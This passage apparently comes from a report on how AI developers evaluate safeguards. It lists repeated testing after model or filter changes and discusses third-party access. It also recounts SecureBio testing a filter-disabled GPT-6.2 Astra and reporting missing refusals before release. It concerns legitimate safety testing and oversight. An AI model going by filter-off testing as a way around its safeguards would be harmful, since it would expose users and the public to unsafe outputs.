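6. **Upkeep.** The developer repeats the tests after each change to the model or the filter, and on a schedule in between.

Outsiders should be able to check this evidence, but they need the developer's cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK AI Security Institute might not get to test the two companies' new models. A month later, OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the filter turned off. SecureBio reported the missing refusals within four days, more than two weeks before the model's release.
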